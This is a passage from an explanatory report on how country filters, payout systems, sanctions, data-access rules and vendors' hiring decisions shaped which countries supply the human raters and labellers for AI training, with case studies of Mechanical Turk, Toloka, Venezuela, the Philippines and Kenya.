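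By contrast, 30 and 22 per cent of respondents were Filipino in OpenAI's two early surveys of raters hired through Upwork and vendors. Those surveys were small and asked about nationality, not residence, but neither problem is likely to explain such a wide gap. Labs with no opinion about Filipino raters could still have differed in how many they hired. A lab that used Mechanical Turk would have found very few even without a country filter, while one that used Upwork or Scale AI might have hired many.

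### Filters and the clock

Clients narrowed the pool further by restricting some tasks to workers in the United States. In a week of activity on the site, Pew found this restriction on 19 per cent of task groups, which are batches of similar tasks. Academic clients applied it to 39 per cent of their groups and businesses to 16 per cent. A group could contain one survey or thousands of images, so these figures do not measure the share of work or pay that was closed to workers outside the United States.

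They do suggest that the country filter was optional in practice, since most business clients managed without it, at least on the tasks of the time, many of which were simple jobs such as labelling pictures. Researchers who wanted opinions had more reason to care where people lived, since a survey of American voters needs Americans. Comparing chatbot answers resembles both kinds of work. A client could treat it as a quality check that any careful reader of English can do, or as an opinion poll, which would be a much stronger reason to filter by country.

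The filter restricting tasks to the United States removed only a quarter of the workers, because the pool was already 75 per cent American. But a worker in India lost access to about two-fifths of the academic task groups, even before any other condition applied.

The mix of workers' countries also varied with the time of day. At 10:00 UTC, mid-afternoon in India and before dawn in New York, about 45 per cent of the people who took the tracker survey were American. At midnight UTC, early evening in New York, about 90 per cent were. A client who posted a small job with no country filter at that hour could easily have received almost all the judgments from Americans, whereas a job posted before dawn in New York might have gone mostly to people elsewhere.

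The busiest hours fell overnight for workers in India. Pew reports that activity peaked at 2 p.m. US Eastern time and stayed fairly steady until 9 p.m., roughly 12:30 to 7:30 a.m. in India. These figures count the task groups that workers completed, not those on offer, so the lull in the American morning may mean only that Americans were asleep. But a popular task posted in the American afternoon could be gone before most people in India woke up.

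The effect of geography is hard to see in the finished data. A large batch of tasks that stays open for several days will draw workers from many time zones, while a short one will draw whoever is awake at the time. A paper that reports only that its workers came from Mechanical Turk omits the country filter and the time of posting, either of which could have changed who gave the answers.

Amazon also limited clients by country, accepting them from only 49 in 2019. A company in any other country could not use the site to collect local people's preferences, even if they had accounts.

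### The closure of Mechanical Turk

In early July 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers after 30 July. On 25 August it announced that the service would close on 30 September, which gave people who relied on it about a month to find other work. Amazon explained the decision in one sentence on the home page, "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close Amazon Mechanical Turk". According to Kauffman, only some workers saw the notice, and an email followed two days later.

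Others have offered fuller explanations of the closure. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, told CNBC that Mechanical Turk had been in decline for years as Amazon invested less in it and rivals attracted its workers. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) also cites a 2023 Swiss study that found up to 46 per cent of workers were using AI models to do their tasks. If a worker pastes in a chatbot's verdict, their country has little bearing on the answer. Amazon has not confirmed either explanation.

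TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk, and the closure notes in Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) mention none. TechRepublic and The Next Web both listed Scale AI, Prolific and Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, as alternatives. In In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, Pawloski wrote that Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific had already taken much of the market. On its *Connect* page, CloudResearch invites researchers to move their studies to its own platform. The company had sold a toolkit for running studies on Mechanical Turk, which it retired on the day the site closed.

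The closure also affected clients who had never opened a Mechanical Turk account. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had built the marketplace into two of its services, Ground Truth for labelling data and Augmented AI for human review of a model's output. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, Ground Truth clients could use Mechanical Turk, a vendor or their own staff. Since 30 September they can use only vendors or their own staff, and Ground Truth has been closed to new customers since July.

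AWS told clients in *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* not to send the crowd any material containing personal information. That would have ruled out many real chatbot conversations, which often include names, health problems or job details. A company that wanted ratings of such conversations through AWS therefore needed a vendor or its own employees long before the marketplace closed.

On Mechanical Turk, a client could admit workers from every country on the site by leaving the country filter off. A client that moves to a vendor can choose only from the people the vendor has recruited. The move also makes the workforce harder for outsiders to study. Researchers could track Mechanical Turk's workforce because anyone could pay a worker five cents to say where they lived. They can still run surveys on a research panel such as Prolific, but they can't add a questionnaire to a vendor's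 private queue of rating tasks.

### Where the work is advertised now

Job advertisements give some idea of who can join the platforms today. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) collects vacancies hourly from the public job boards of about 60 platforms. On 5 December 2026 it listed 4,968 open roles. Of these, 96 per cent were remote, but only 18 per cent, or about 900, were open to applicants worldwide.

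Nearly all the work could be done at home, so office attendance can't explain why so little of it was open to everyone. Some limits will have come from the task itself. A company that wants Vietnamese speech needs people who speak Vietnamese, but requiring them to live in Vietnam is an additional restriction.

Two of the advertisements show how specific the conditions can be. Turing, which supplies specialists to AI companies, wanted "AI Assistant Raters - US Based". The platform micro1 wanted an English language expert in Nigeria, a role its site lists under transcription and audio. Both jobs were remote and required good English. The American job was to rate an assistant, while the Nigerian one seems to have been about speech, and micro1 may have wanted a Nigerian accent. The advertisements show that a platform can recruit English speakers in a country without asking them which answers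 they prefer, though two examples don't establish a pattern.

The snapshot has several weaknesses as a measure of access. An advertisement may lead to one job or a thousand, and it does not show how many hours people eventually work. Two of the roles near the top of the list had been up for more than a year, so they may have been standing invitations to apply. The total also includes voice recording, transcription and management jobs alongside preference ratings. The site has a commercial interest in making the market look large, because it offers to find experts for AI companies and run their projects.

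Pay data also shows that platforms recruit in different places. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, Surge AI had the highest median rate for work in law, medicine and finance, at $300 an hour. That was 25 times the lowest, $12 at Welo Data, and the site attributes the gap partly to the two companies hiring in different countries. Among roles open to US residents, Surge AI's rate was still the highest, but it was only 12.5 times the lowest, $24 at Volga Partners. A lab that changes vendor to save money may therefore change the nationality of its raters without meaning to.

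A count of people hired is better evidence than a count of advertisements. Deel, which handles contracts and payroll for companies that employ people abroad, found more than 70,000 people training AI systems for over 600 organisations in 2025, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. The United States had 58 per cent of them, India 7.2 per cent, the Philippines 4.6 per cent, Canada 2.1 per cent and Kenya 1.7 per cent.

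ITPro presents these figures as shares of the world's AI trainers, but they more likely describe people whose contracts go through Deel, since those are the people Deel can count. That would leave out workers whom a vendor pays directly and those in many outsourcing offices. The category is also broad, ranging from basic annotation to expert advice on medicine and economics. Even so, the figures suggest that a large American workforce remained after the move away from Mechanical Turk, and that people in Kenya find work through these channels. Kenya had about 1,200 of these workers by Deel's numbers, but it supplied none of the raters in the three sections of NVIDIA's data that Scale AI managed.

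## How do payment systems and sanctions decide who can be paid?

Payment problems probably don't explain why Scale AI supplied no raters in Kenya for NVIDIA, since other platforms pay Kenyans into local bank accounts. In some countries, though, people can register, pass the tests and do good work, but have no way to collect their money. Their earnings pass through a payout system, the chain of processors, digital wallets and banks between a platform and a rater. Governments forbid some of these payments through sanctions. Companies also refuse many legal payments, and a rater may never learn whether sanctions or a company's decision blocked the money.

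### From an approved task to a bank account

Under Mechanical Turk's rules as of July 2026, two months before the site closed, people could first drop out at the tax interview and identity check. Workers outside the United States gave the details for a W-8, the form on which foreigners certify their status to the US tax authority. They also had to agree to work only outside the country, and were supposed to tell Amazon if they did any tasks while visiting.

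The client had up to 30 days to approve a finished task. Once approved, the payment appeared in the worker's balance in US dollars. Amazon held new workers' earnings until the workers had been active for at least 10 days. After that, they could make one transfer a day or schedule transfers every three, seven, 14 or 30 days.

Workers' country mattered most when they withdrew their earnings. Workers in the United States could transfer the money to a bank account or convert it into an Amazon.com gift card. Workers elsewhere could only get the gift card unless Amazon deemed them eligible for bank transfers. Even then, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* allowed transfers only to US accounts on ACH, the network that American banks use for direct deposits. An eligible worker in Manila might therefore use a service such as Hyperwallet to receive the dollars, convert them into pesos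 and send them to a local bank, but would then also be subject to that company's terms.

Amazon's FAQs gave no criteria for which foreign workers could receive cash. On the workers' forum MTurk Crowd, one anonymous worker compared the process to a lottery, but noticed that nearly everyone chosen had high earnings or an account at least two or three months old. One worker's impression is weak evidence of how Amazon chose, but it suggests that new foreign workers could not tell whether they would ever receive cash. Amazon also reserved the right to change or withdraw payment options in particular places at any time.

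An Amazon gift card is useful to a student who wants headphones, if Amazon ships them to her country, but much less useful to a parent who has to pay the rent. Paying in gift cards therefore probably affects which people in a country take the work, as well as how many.

Sanctions also applied at this stage, because workers had to warrant that neither they nor their bank was under sanctions. A worker who was not sanctioned herself could still fail this requirement because her bank was. Foreign workers who left a balance untouched for long enough might lose it to the state of Delaware under US unclaimed property laws.

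These rules now apply only to people still waiting to be paid. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), workers had until 30 November to check their payment details on the site, a month longer than Amazon first allowed. Anyone who missed the deadline has to contact customer service.

### Rupee payments in India

The best evidence that a payout rule can change a workforce comes from India. Amazon at first paid cash only to workers with American bank accounts, which Ipeirotis says discouraged people in other countries, but it then began paying Indian workers in rupees. In the surveys in *Who Are the Crowdworkers*, Indians made up 5 per cent of respondents in November 2008 and 36 per cent a year later.

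Most of the increase had therefore happened before Ipeirotis ran his survey in February 2010, though its exact size by then is less certain. Ipeirotis counted more Americans than Indians, but *Ethics and tactics*, an article on the working lives of the site's users, reports more Indians than Americans in the same month, 46 per cent to 39. The Indian share was far above 5 per cent in both surveys.

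Rupee payments were not the only change in those years. In *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), a post on his blog Behind the Enemy Lines, Ipeirotis also points to the recession, which left many people at home looking for money. But it would have drawn in Americans as well as Indians, so it doesn't readily explain why the balance between them changed.

Before the rupee payments, 70 to 80 per cent of workers were American, about 5 per cent were Indian, and the remaining 15 to 25 per cent lived elsewhere. By Ipeirotis's 2010 survey, India's share had grown about sevenfold, to 34 per cent, while the share from all other countries had hardly changed, at 19.2 per cent. The comparison is rough, but this is what one would expect if cash was the main cause of India's growth, since Ipeirotis mentions a new cash option only for Indians. India also had many educated English speakers with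 internet access, so the same change might have had less effect in another country.

Cash probably mattered more to Indian workers because more of them depended on it. About 27 per cent said they sometimes or always needed the money to make basic ends meet, compared with 14 per cent of Americans.

The gain did not last, probably in large part because Amazon later restricted new accounts from abroad. By July 2026, Amazon also no longer offered payment in rupees and paid everyone in dollars or gift cards. Indian workers who wanted cash then had to qualify for it, as workers in Peru did, under criteria that Amazon did not explain.

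### Country lists, minimum payouts and fees

Many platforms pay workers through payment companies such as PayPal, Payoneer and Stripe. A platform may support only some of the countries that a payment company covers, and may add its own conditions. Clickworker, one of the outside vendors connected to Microsoft's rating platform, offers PayPal and Payoneer in "multiple countries", along with several kinds of bank transfer. OpenTrain AI's *Payout country availability* lists where the platform can pay freelancers through Stripe. The table also includes the terms that Toloka (2023), a task marketplace then owned by the Russian technology group Yandex, published that November.

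| Platform | Payment method | Where it was available | Minimum payout | Stated fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickworker | PayPal | Multiple countries | €10 | – |
| Clickworker | Payoneer | Multiple countries | €20 or $20 | – |
| Clickworker | Bank transfer | EU, US and a few other countries | €10 in the EU, $10 in the US, €20 elsewhere | – |
| OpenTrain AI, May 2026 | Stripe, to a local bank | 120 countries and territories | – | – |
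| Toloka, November 2023 | Payoneer | Almost everywhere | $20 | 2%, plus $1 charged by Payoneer |
| Toloka, November 2023 | Papara wallet | Turkey | $0.05 | 2% |
| Toloka, November 2023 | QIWI wallet | Certain countries | $0.05 to $1 | 1–3% |

Of these lists, only OpenTrain AI's names every country where the company can pay people. It includes lower-income countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines, but leaves out Brazil, Ukraine, Uganda, Nepal and mainland China. The United States has no embargo on any of the omitted countries as a whole, so sanctions don't obviously explain why they are missing. OpenTrain AI says only that it cannot pay people there and has no published timetable for adding countries.

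Other companies can pay people in some of the places where OpenTrain AI can't. The Palestinian territories and mainland China are missing from OpenTrain AI's list, but NVIDIA's vendors had raters in both. When a place is missing from one company's list, a vendor with a reason to recruit there may still find another way to pay people.

Raters can also fail to meet the conditions of an available payment method. Clickworker requires a PayPal account to be in the worker's own name, to have passed PayPal's identity checks and to be able to receive euros. For direct transfers outside the EU, the bank account must be in the country where the worker lives, so a Venezuelan who has moved to Bogotá but has only a Venezuelan account would not qualify. Clickworker warns people that it cannot pay them if they can't use any of the methods it offers.

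Withdrawal minimums and fees are hardest on people who earn little. Under Toloka's 2023 terms, a rater who made $5 a week and could withdraw only through Payoneer would have needed four weeks to reach the $20 minimum. Toloka's 2 per cent fee and Payoneer's $1 charge would then have left her with $18.60, a loss of 7 per cent.

She might still not have been able to spend it. Toloka warned that Payoneer could set a higher minimum for moving money onward, and gave $50 as an example. With that minimum, she would have needed three $20 withdrawals, leaving her with $55.80 in Payoneer after 12 weeks. If she had let $60 build up in Toloka and withdrawn it all at once, she would have had $57.80. Both figures exclude any Payoneer or bank charges for converting the money and paying it out.

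A rater who made $100 a week could have withdrawn it weekly, since it exceeded the $50 minimum, and kept $97 each time. A rater in Turkey who made only $5 could have moved $4.90 to a Papara wallet after the first week. The difference between the two low earners comes entirely from the wallets available in their countries. Where the first payment takes three months, people who rate for an hour or two a week are probably more likely to give up, which would leave the platform with a higher proportion of heavy users there.

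Outsourcing companies with local offices avoid much of the difficulty of paying workers abroad. Sama, for example, had employees in Nairobi on monthly pay, and its clients could pay the company instead of sending small sums to each worker. Payout systems therefore restrict open marketplaces more than they restrict these companies, although sanctions apply to both.

### What US law forbids

Most of the labs and vendors whose rater pools are documented are American, so US sanctions, administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), matter most here. Some programmes are comprehensive and bar Americans from almost all business with a country or region unless an exemption or a licence allows it. Others target particular people, companies, banks or kinds of trade.

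As of December 2026, the comprehensive sanctions programmes cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine, which Mondaq lists as Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. An American vendor that bought ratings from someone in Tehran would be importing a service from Iran, which requires authorisation. Under the Iranian programme, residence counts for more than nationality, so an Iranian engineer living in Toronto can generally work for an American company.

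Even comprehensive sanctions programmes have exceptions. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that in May the US government turned its decades-old embargo on Cuba into a modern comprehensive programme. At the same time, OFAC issued a general licence for transactions that the older Cuban regulations authorised, according to its *Counter Terrorism and Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation and Designations Updates* (2026). A company would have to work out whether a particular job fell under one of those authorisations, and few would do that to hire a handful of raters.

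Syria was under comprehensive sanctions until 30 June 2025, when President Trump ended the programme by signing *Executive Order 14312* (2025). According to an advisory from OFAC and other agencies, sanctions remain on Bashar al-Assad, his associates, human rights abusers and drug traffickers, among others. The Caesar Act, a 2019 law that threatened foreign companies with sanctions for significant dealings with the Syrian government, remained in force until Congress repealed it in December 2025, according to the law firm Willkie's *United States amends Tri-Seal Advisory to reflect Caesar Act repeal* (2026).

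American vendors can therefore now legally hire an ordinary person in Damascus. But Syria was still missing from OpenTrain AI's payout list in May 2026, ten months after the embargo ended. Stripe may have been cautious, or Syrian banks may have lacked the necessary connections after years of isolation. Either would show that an embargo can still affect payments after it ends.

US sanctions on Venezuela target the government and the companies it owns, including banks, rather than the whole population. A worker could therefore be allowed to take a job but be hard to pay if her account was with a state bank. In April 2026, OFAC licensed financial services involving certain Venezuelan banks (*Venezuela-related Designation Removal; Issuance of Venezuela-related General Licenses and Frequently Asked Question*, 2026). According to Global Sanctions' *US issues general licences for Venezuela Government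 contracts and bank transactions* (2026), there were four such banks, including the central bank and Banco de Venezuela.

This eased the sanctions without ending them. They still blocked the state oil company in late November (Martinez, *Venezuela Sanctions Explained*, 2026). Most of the new licences also exclude transactions that involve anyone in Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). A payment company has to check such conditions before it relies on a licence, and the Treasury can change them. OpenTrain AI did not list Venezuela in May 2026 either, though that was only weeks after the banking licence.

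American sanctions on Russia are narrower than the embargo on Iran. They include sanctions on named people and companies, among them major banks, and bans on particular imports such as crude oil. They were still in force in June 2026, when OFAC amended two licences and eight pieces of guidance, according to its *Cuba Designation; Russia-related Designations Removals and Designation Update* (2026). US law has no general ban on paying an ordinary person in Moscow to compare chatbot answers, but the vendor would have to check who the person is, which bank receives the money and whether any of the narrower bans covers the work.

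### Rules on what raters may see

A newer American rule concerns the data that foreign workers can see. The Justice Department issued it in January 2025 as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), and it took effect that April. *Data Security*, the department's overview of the programme, says the measures "are effectively export controls". The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*.

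The rule applies to data related to the US government and to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans, such as health, financial, biometric and precise location data. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, it covers cases where a country of concern, or a person linked to one, gains access to this data through data brokerage or through a vendor, employment or investment agreement. Hiring raters would usually involve a vendor or employment agreement.

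Suppose a lab wants people in Shanghai to compare answers to invented questions about baking bread. The rule wouldn't apply, because the raters would see no sensitive data about Americans. The rule probably would apply if the lab sent them a very large set of real conversations in which American users described their illnesses.

Even then, the law might not forbid the work. The rule classes vendor and employment agreements as "restricted", so a company can go ahead if it meets security requirements. But it has to know what its data contain and who will see them, and Department of Justice guidance warns of civil and criminal penalties for evasion. The National Law Review advises companies to examine their vendors outside the six countries as well. A vendor in Singapore might, for example, pass work to a subcontractor in Shenzhen.

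A lab that wants ratings in Mandarin can avoid most of this trouble by hiring in Taiwan or Singapore. It would then miss the preferences of people in mainland China, whom it could legally have included if it had chosen to pay for compliance. NVIDIA published its breakdown, which includes raters in China, in the year the rule took effect, so the breakdown can't show whether companies have since moved such work elsewhere.

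| Place | US sanctions in December 2026 | Country of concern under the data rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Comprehensive | Yes |
| Crimea, so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics | Comprehensive | Not named separately |
| Russia | Named people, companies and banks, plus bans on some trade | Yes |
| Venezuela | Government and state-owned companies, with licensed exceptions | Yes |
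| China | Named people and companies | Yes |
| Syria | Comprehensive programme over, sanctions on named people remain | No |

### Toloka and the raters in Russia

Payment companies left Russia faster and more completely than sanctions required. Upwork listed the dates in a notice to freelancers, *Updates Relating to Recent Events in Eastern Europe*. PayPal stopped serving customers in Russia on 5 March 2022, nine days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Visa and Mastercard followed a day later. Payoneer stopped accepting new Russian customers on 5 March but kept its existing ones.

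Platforms that relied on these payment companies could then no longer pay people, even if the platforms had not decided to exclude them. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *Internet gigs another cost of Russia war* reports that the streaming site Twitch told its Russian streamers it could not pay them because of sanctions on payment services.

Payoneer's remaining Russian customers lost their accounts at the end of 2022. The music distributor TuneCore's *Payoneer will no longer serve Russian clients or Russian bank accounts* (2022) gives the date as 16 December. Until then, many artists and activists had used Payoneer to move donations to unsanctioned Russian banks, according to Global Voices' *International money transfer routes are evaporating for Russians* (2022). Such transfers had evidently remained possible for more than eight months. Payoneer itself ended them, perhaps because checking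 each customer and bank cost too much relative to the income they brought in, though neither source gives its reasons.

Bank transfers were also unreliable. Global Voices spoke to a woman whose husband, a sailor, had been waiting for his salary since 1 November. The sending bank said it had completed the payment, but the receiving bank said it didn't have the money. Global Voices found that transfers could disappear for months into correspondent banks, which pass money between banks that have no direct relationship.

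These changes seriously affected Toloka, which belonged to a Russian group but recruited workers in many countries. By March 2023 it was telling users from Russia that they couldn't withdraw money through Payoneer, its most widely available method (Toloka, 2023). By November it was dropping PayPal for everyone. Of its other withdrawal methods, Papara was for Turkey, and Toloka did not name the countries where QIWI worked, so it isn't clear from these terms how a worker in Russia could still withdraw money.

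Toloka's Russian business then separated from the rest. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Russia ran the platform. Yandex's Russian arm created a separate site, Yandex Tasks, for Russian users and clients, and began moving the clients there in December 2023. The Continent (2024) reports that Yandex sold all its Russian assets to a group of Russian investors for around $5 billion in July 2024. Toloka stayed with the Dutch parent company, which renamed itself Nebius Group.

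Workers in Russia could therefore still find tasks, but on a site built for Russian clients. If Western companies kept buying ratings from Toloka, they would have drawn on a pool with fewer people in Russia, though the Bureau doesn't say how many workers moved. NVIDIA's data includes no raters in Russia, which would fit such a change across the industry, but Translated, the company that supplied the Russian-language comparisons, may have had other reasons for not using raters there.

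Yandex Tasks also pays workers outside Russia. It pays workers in Turkey through Papara, and those in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan can use a local wallet called OSON, according to Yandex's *OSON*. Yandex's *My money* says OSON users can withdraw as little as $0.50 for a 1 per cent fee. Someone in Tashkent who earns $5 a week can therefore withdraw it immediately, whereas under Toloka's 2023 terms she would have had to save for a month if Payoneer was her only option. Such payment terms could attract Central Asian workers to a Russian platform even without sanctions pushing them there.

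Sanctions can also stop a client from buying work. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned NTechLab and Tevian, two companies whose facial recognition software Moscow used to find and detain protesters. The Bureau found that both had posted tasks on Toloka, and that people in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done them. There was some evidence that work continued after the sanctions. Toloka replied that the two companies had contracts only with its Russian subsidiary, that the amount of work during the move to Yandex Tasks was immaterial, and that its European, Swiss and American companies had never served them.

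The tasks involved photographing faces and marking people in images, so they weren't preference judgments. But they show that European sanctions law can affect a worker in Dhaka even though nobody has sanctioned Bangladesh. The worker loses the job if the platform obeys the law and drops such a client, and banks may freeze the client's payments if it doesn't.

### The grey list

Companies may also stay away from a country because it has a reputation for weak financial controls. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to correct weaknesses and are under closer monitoring. Banks consider a listing when they assess risk, and some may avoid a listed country altogether, even though the listing does not forbid payments.

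The Philippines was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from June 2021 until February 2025, and vendors kept hiring there. Scale AI used raters in the country for NVIDIA's general English questions, and many of them probably did the work before the listing ended. The country also ranked third in Deel's count of AI trainers for 2025. This evidence rules out a general retreat by vendors, but the industry might still have grown faster without the listing.

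OpenTrain AI's payout countries don't follow the grey list either. They include Kenya, Vietnam and Monaco, which the FATF listed in 2023 or 2024, and exclude Brazil, which was not on the list. For a company deciding where to recruit, a working bank connection seems to matter more than a FATF listing. Raters in a listed country may still face slower transfers and extra requests for documents. These are a bigger nuisance for a person withdrawing $20 than for a vendor paying a whole office through a local subsidiary.

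## Why do vendors enter some countries and leave others?

A local subsidiary removes many payment problems, but a vendor will set one up only where it wants a lot of workers. Scale AI set one up in the Philippines in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), the company had first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya because both countries had experience of outsourcing, low wages and many excellent English speakers. Much of its business at the time was labelling images for self-driving cars. Vendors therefore chose some of their best-known sources of labour years before chatbots became popular, for work that hardly depended on the workers' own preferences.

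### What vendors look for

Vendors need good infrastructure as well as low wages. Florian Alexander Schmidt, a professor in Dresden who has studied the data-labelling industry, told MIT Technology Review that it depends on "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure". Workers need a computer, a reliable connection and enough education to follow complicated instructions, and they must lack better job offers. Kenya has many such people. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reports that unemployment among young Kenyans is as high as 67 per cent and that President William Ruto has offered technology companies financial incentives to come.

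How much English workers need depends on the task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who labels data for Appen, puts unfamiliar instructions through Google Translate. Translation may be enough for sorting product photos into jewellery and bags, but it won't help much with deciding which of two English jokes is funnier. A country can therefore supply many image labels but few English preference judgments.

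Time zones are less of an obstacle, because vendors can ask people to work at night. Arends describes a night shift in Nairobi that coincided with noon to 8 p.m. in California, where Sama has its headquarters, though the company may have had other reasons for those hours.

Weak labour law can also attract vendors, according to some of the industry's critics. Rest of World's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* quotes Jessica Pidoux of the non-profit Personaldata.io, who says subcontractors can profit from hiring where governments enforce workers' rights less strictly. The Kenyan activist Nerima Wako-Ojiwa told CBS News that many companies shut down and move to a neighbouring country when workers push for protection. Neither names a company that moved for this reason, and a vendor would be unlikely to admit it. But governments that want the jobs have a motive to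 regulate lightly. *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (Tan and Cabato, 2023) cites officials in the Philippines who worried that regulation would stifle a young industry.

Workers can make a country more expensive for a vendor. About 200 people are suing Sama and Meta in Kenya over working conditions they say caused them psychological harm. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Such claims probably worry a company with employees and an office more than a platform whose workers are contractors working from home.

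Clients' requirements also affect where vendors recruit. Tan and Cabato report that Scale AI began looking for more contractors in the United States when it won work on sensitive data for the Department of Defense. Other clients need speakers of a particular language, which may limit the vendor to a few countries even if wages there are high.

Bad publicity can make a client leave. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's camera glasses were capturing intimate footage, and Sama's workers in Nairobi were training the AI systems for those glasses. Grace, the worker Arends interviewed, said that Meta emptied the workers' task queues around midnight on the day the article came out. Sama announced the redundancies two months later. Grace and her colleagues were told that the article was the reason, and the timing supports this, but neither Meta nor Sama answered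 Arends's questions.

### Venezuela

Venezuela's economy collapsed just as carmakers began spending heavily on self-driving cars. By 2017 the carmakers wanted people to label huge amounts of video with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Hyperinflation had destroyed the value of Venezuelan salaries, so engineers and graduates looked for work that paid in dollars. Many used laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren a few years earlier.

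By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the labelling platforms Hive Micro and Spare5, and they made up 75 per cent of the platforms' workforces, according to MIT Technology Review's account of Schmidt's research. The estimate counts registrations, so Venezuelans' share of the completed work may have been quite different.

The platforms hadn't planned this, and Schmidt called it "a freak coincidence". Scale AI followed its competitors into Venezuela in 2019, after noticing more sign-ups there. It then recruited aggressively through referral codes and social media advertisements for work on lidar, the laser scans self-driving cars use to measure their surroundings. Later that year, Uber bought the company that ran Spare5 and restricted access to the platform, so many of its Venezuelan workers moved to Scale's Remotasks.

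In early 2020 Scale invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, a programme with training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Within months it had stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week. It cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment. Scale had also struggled to move money into Venezuela, whose state banks were under US sanctions. At one point it switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled the local currency better.

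Many workers say they never received their final payment. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, said the company had no record of outstanding payments or related complaints from the programme. One worker showed MIT Technology Review screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service had marked as resolved without paying her.

The work in these accounts was mostly labelling images, video and lidar scans, with some content moderation. None of it involved comparing chatbot answers, so the 75 per cent figure is no evidence that Venezuelans' preferences trained language models. The figure is still good evidence that an economic crisis can fill a platform with people from one country.

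### The Philippines

Filipinos were working for Remotasks by 2017. In 2019, Scale AI set up a subsidiary, Smart Ecosystem Philippines Inc. (SEPI), which recruited people to work in offices as well as at home. SEPI used at least seven sites in the city of Cagayan de Oro alone, including a five-storey building where about 900 people worked in shifts. It spent more than $2 million on rent in 2021. Former employees told Tan and Cabato in 2023 that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks.

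Tan and Cabato interviewed 36 current and former freelancers, and 34 of them said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Charisse, 23, said she spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and received 30 cents. The legal minimum wage was $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region, and the workers said they often earned far less.

Scale's spokesperson, Anna Franko, replied that delays and interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare" and that the pay system was improving in response to workers' feedback. Remotasks' internal messages, which the reporters had seen, seem to contradict her first claim. In them, supervisors often announced late or missing payments, sometimes several times in a month on one project. However, the 36 people interviewed were not a random sample of the 10,000, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

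Pay had also plunged in 2021. Workers said they could at first make as much as $200 a week, and a former SEPI employee said some projects went from $10 a task to less than one cent. Tan and Cabato place the fall around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, and the owner of an outsourcing firm described a "race to the bottom" between countries. The expansion to India may have pushed rates down. Venezuela is a less likely cause, because Scale had been recruiting there since 2019 and closed its special programme there in the spring of 2021. The pandemic had also brought many more Filipinos onto the platform, which could have lowered rates without any foreign competition.

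Most of the tasks that Tan and Cabato describe involved images, such as telling pedestrians from palm trees, but Filipinos also edited text so that models like ChatGPT would not produce gibberish. Edited text reflects what the editor thinks reads well, so it can teach a model how to write, even though editing isn't the same as choosing between answers. There is also more direct evidence that Filipinos supplied preference data, since they appear in OpenAI's two early surveys and among the raters of NVIDIA's general questions.

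### Kenya

Sama employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya and hired for Meta and OpenAI. CBS News saw documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers say they received between $1.50 and $2 an hour before tax, at most 16 per cent of that rate. The rest had to cover Sama's offices and managers as well as any profit. Sama says its pay was fair for the region. Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate who worked there, disagrees and says the client would have paid $30 for the same job in the United States.

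Wambalo drew boxes around objects in photos and videos, and later sorted through pornography, hate speech and violence to train AI to recognise such content. Sama has since ended its projects involving harmful content. In both tasks, workers sort material into the client's categories rather than choose the better of two answers. Most of the Kenyan work on record was this kind of labelling, which is a reason for caution about linking ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to African English.

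Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, a collection of interviews, describes himself as a former content moderator and data labeller at Sama who helped train ChatGPT during its development. If Kenyans' labels taught a filter which passages to block, their judgment of what counts as hateful may have affected what ChatGPT would discuss, though not which of two acceptable answers it gave.

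Remotasks offered Kenyans work closer to preference rating. Its tasks included copywriting and AI model training as well as labelling media, according to *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024). But "AI model training" is a loose term, and Musau doesn't say how many people did each kind of task.

| Workforce | Work on record | Did workers compare model answers? |
|---|---|---|
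| Venezuela: Hive Micro, Spare5, Appen, Remotasks | Images, video, lidar, content moderation | No sign of it |
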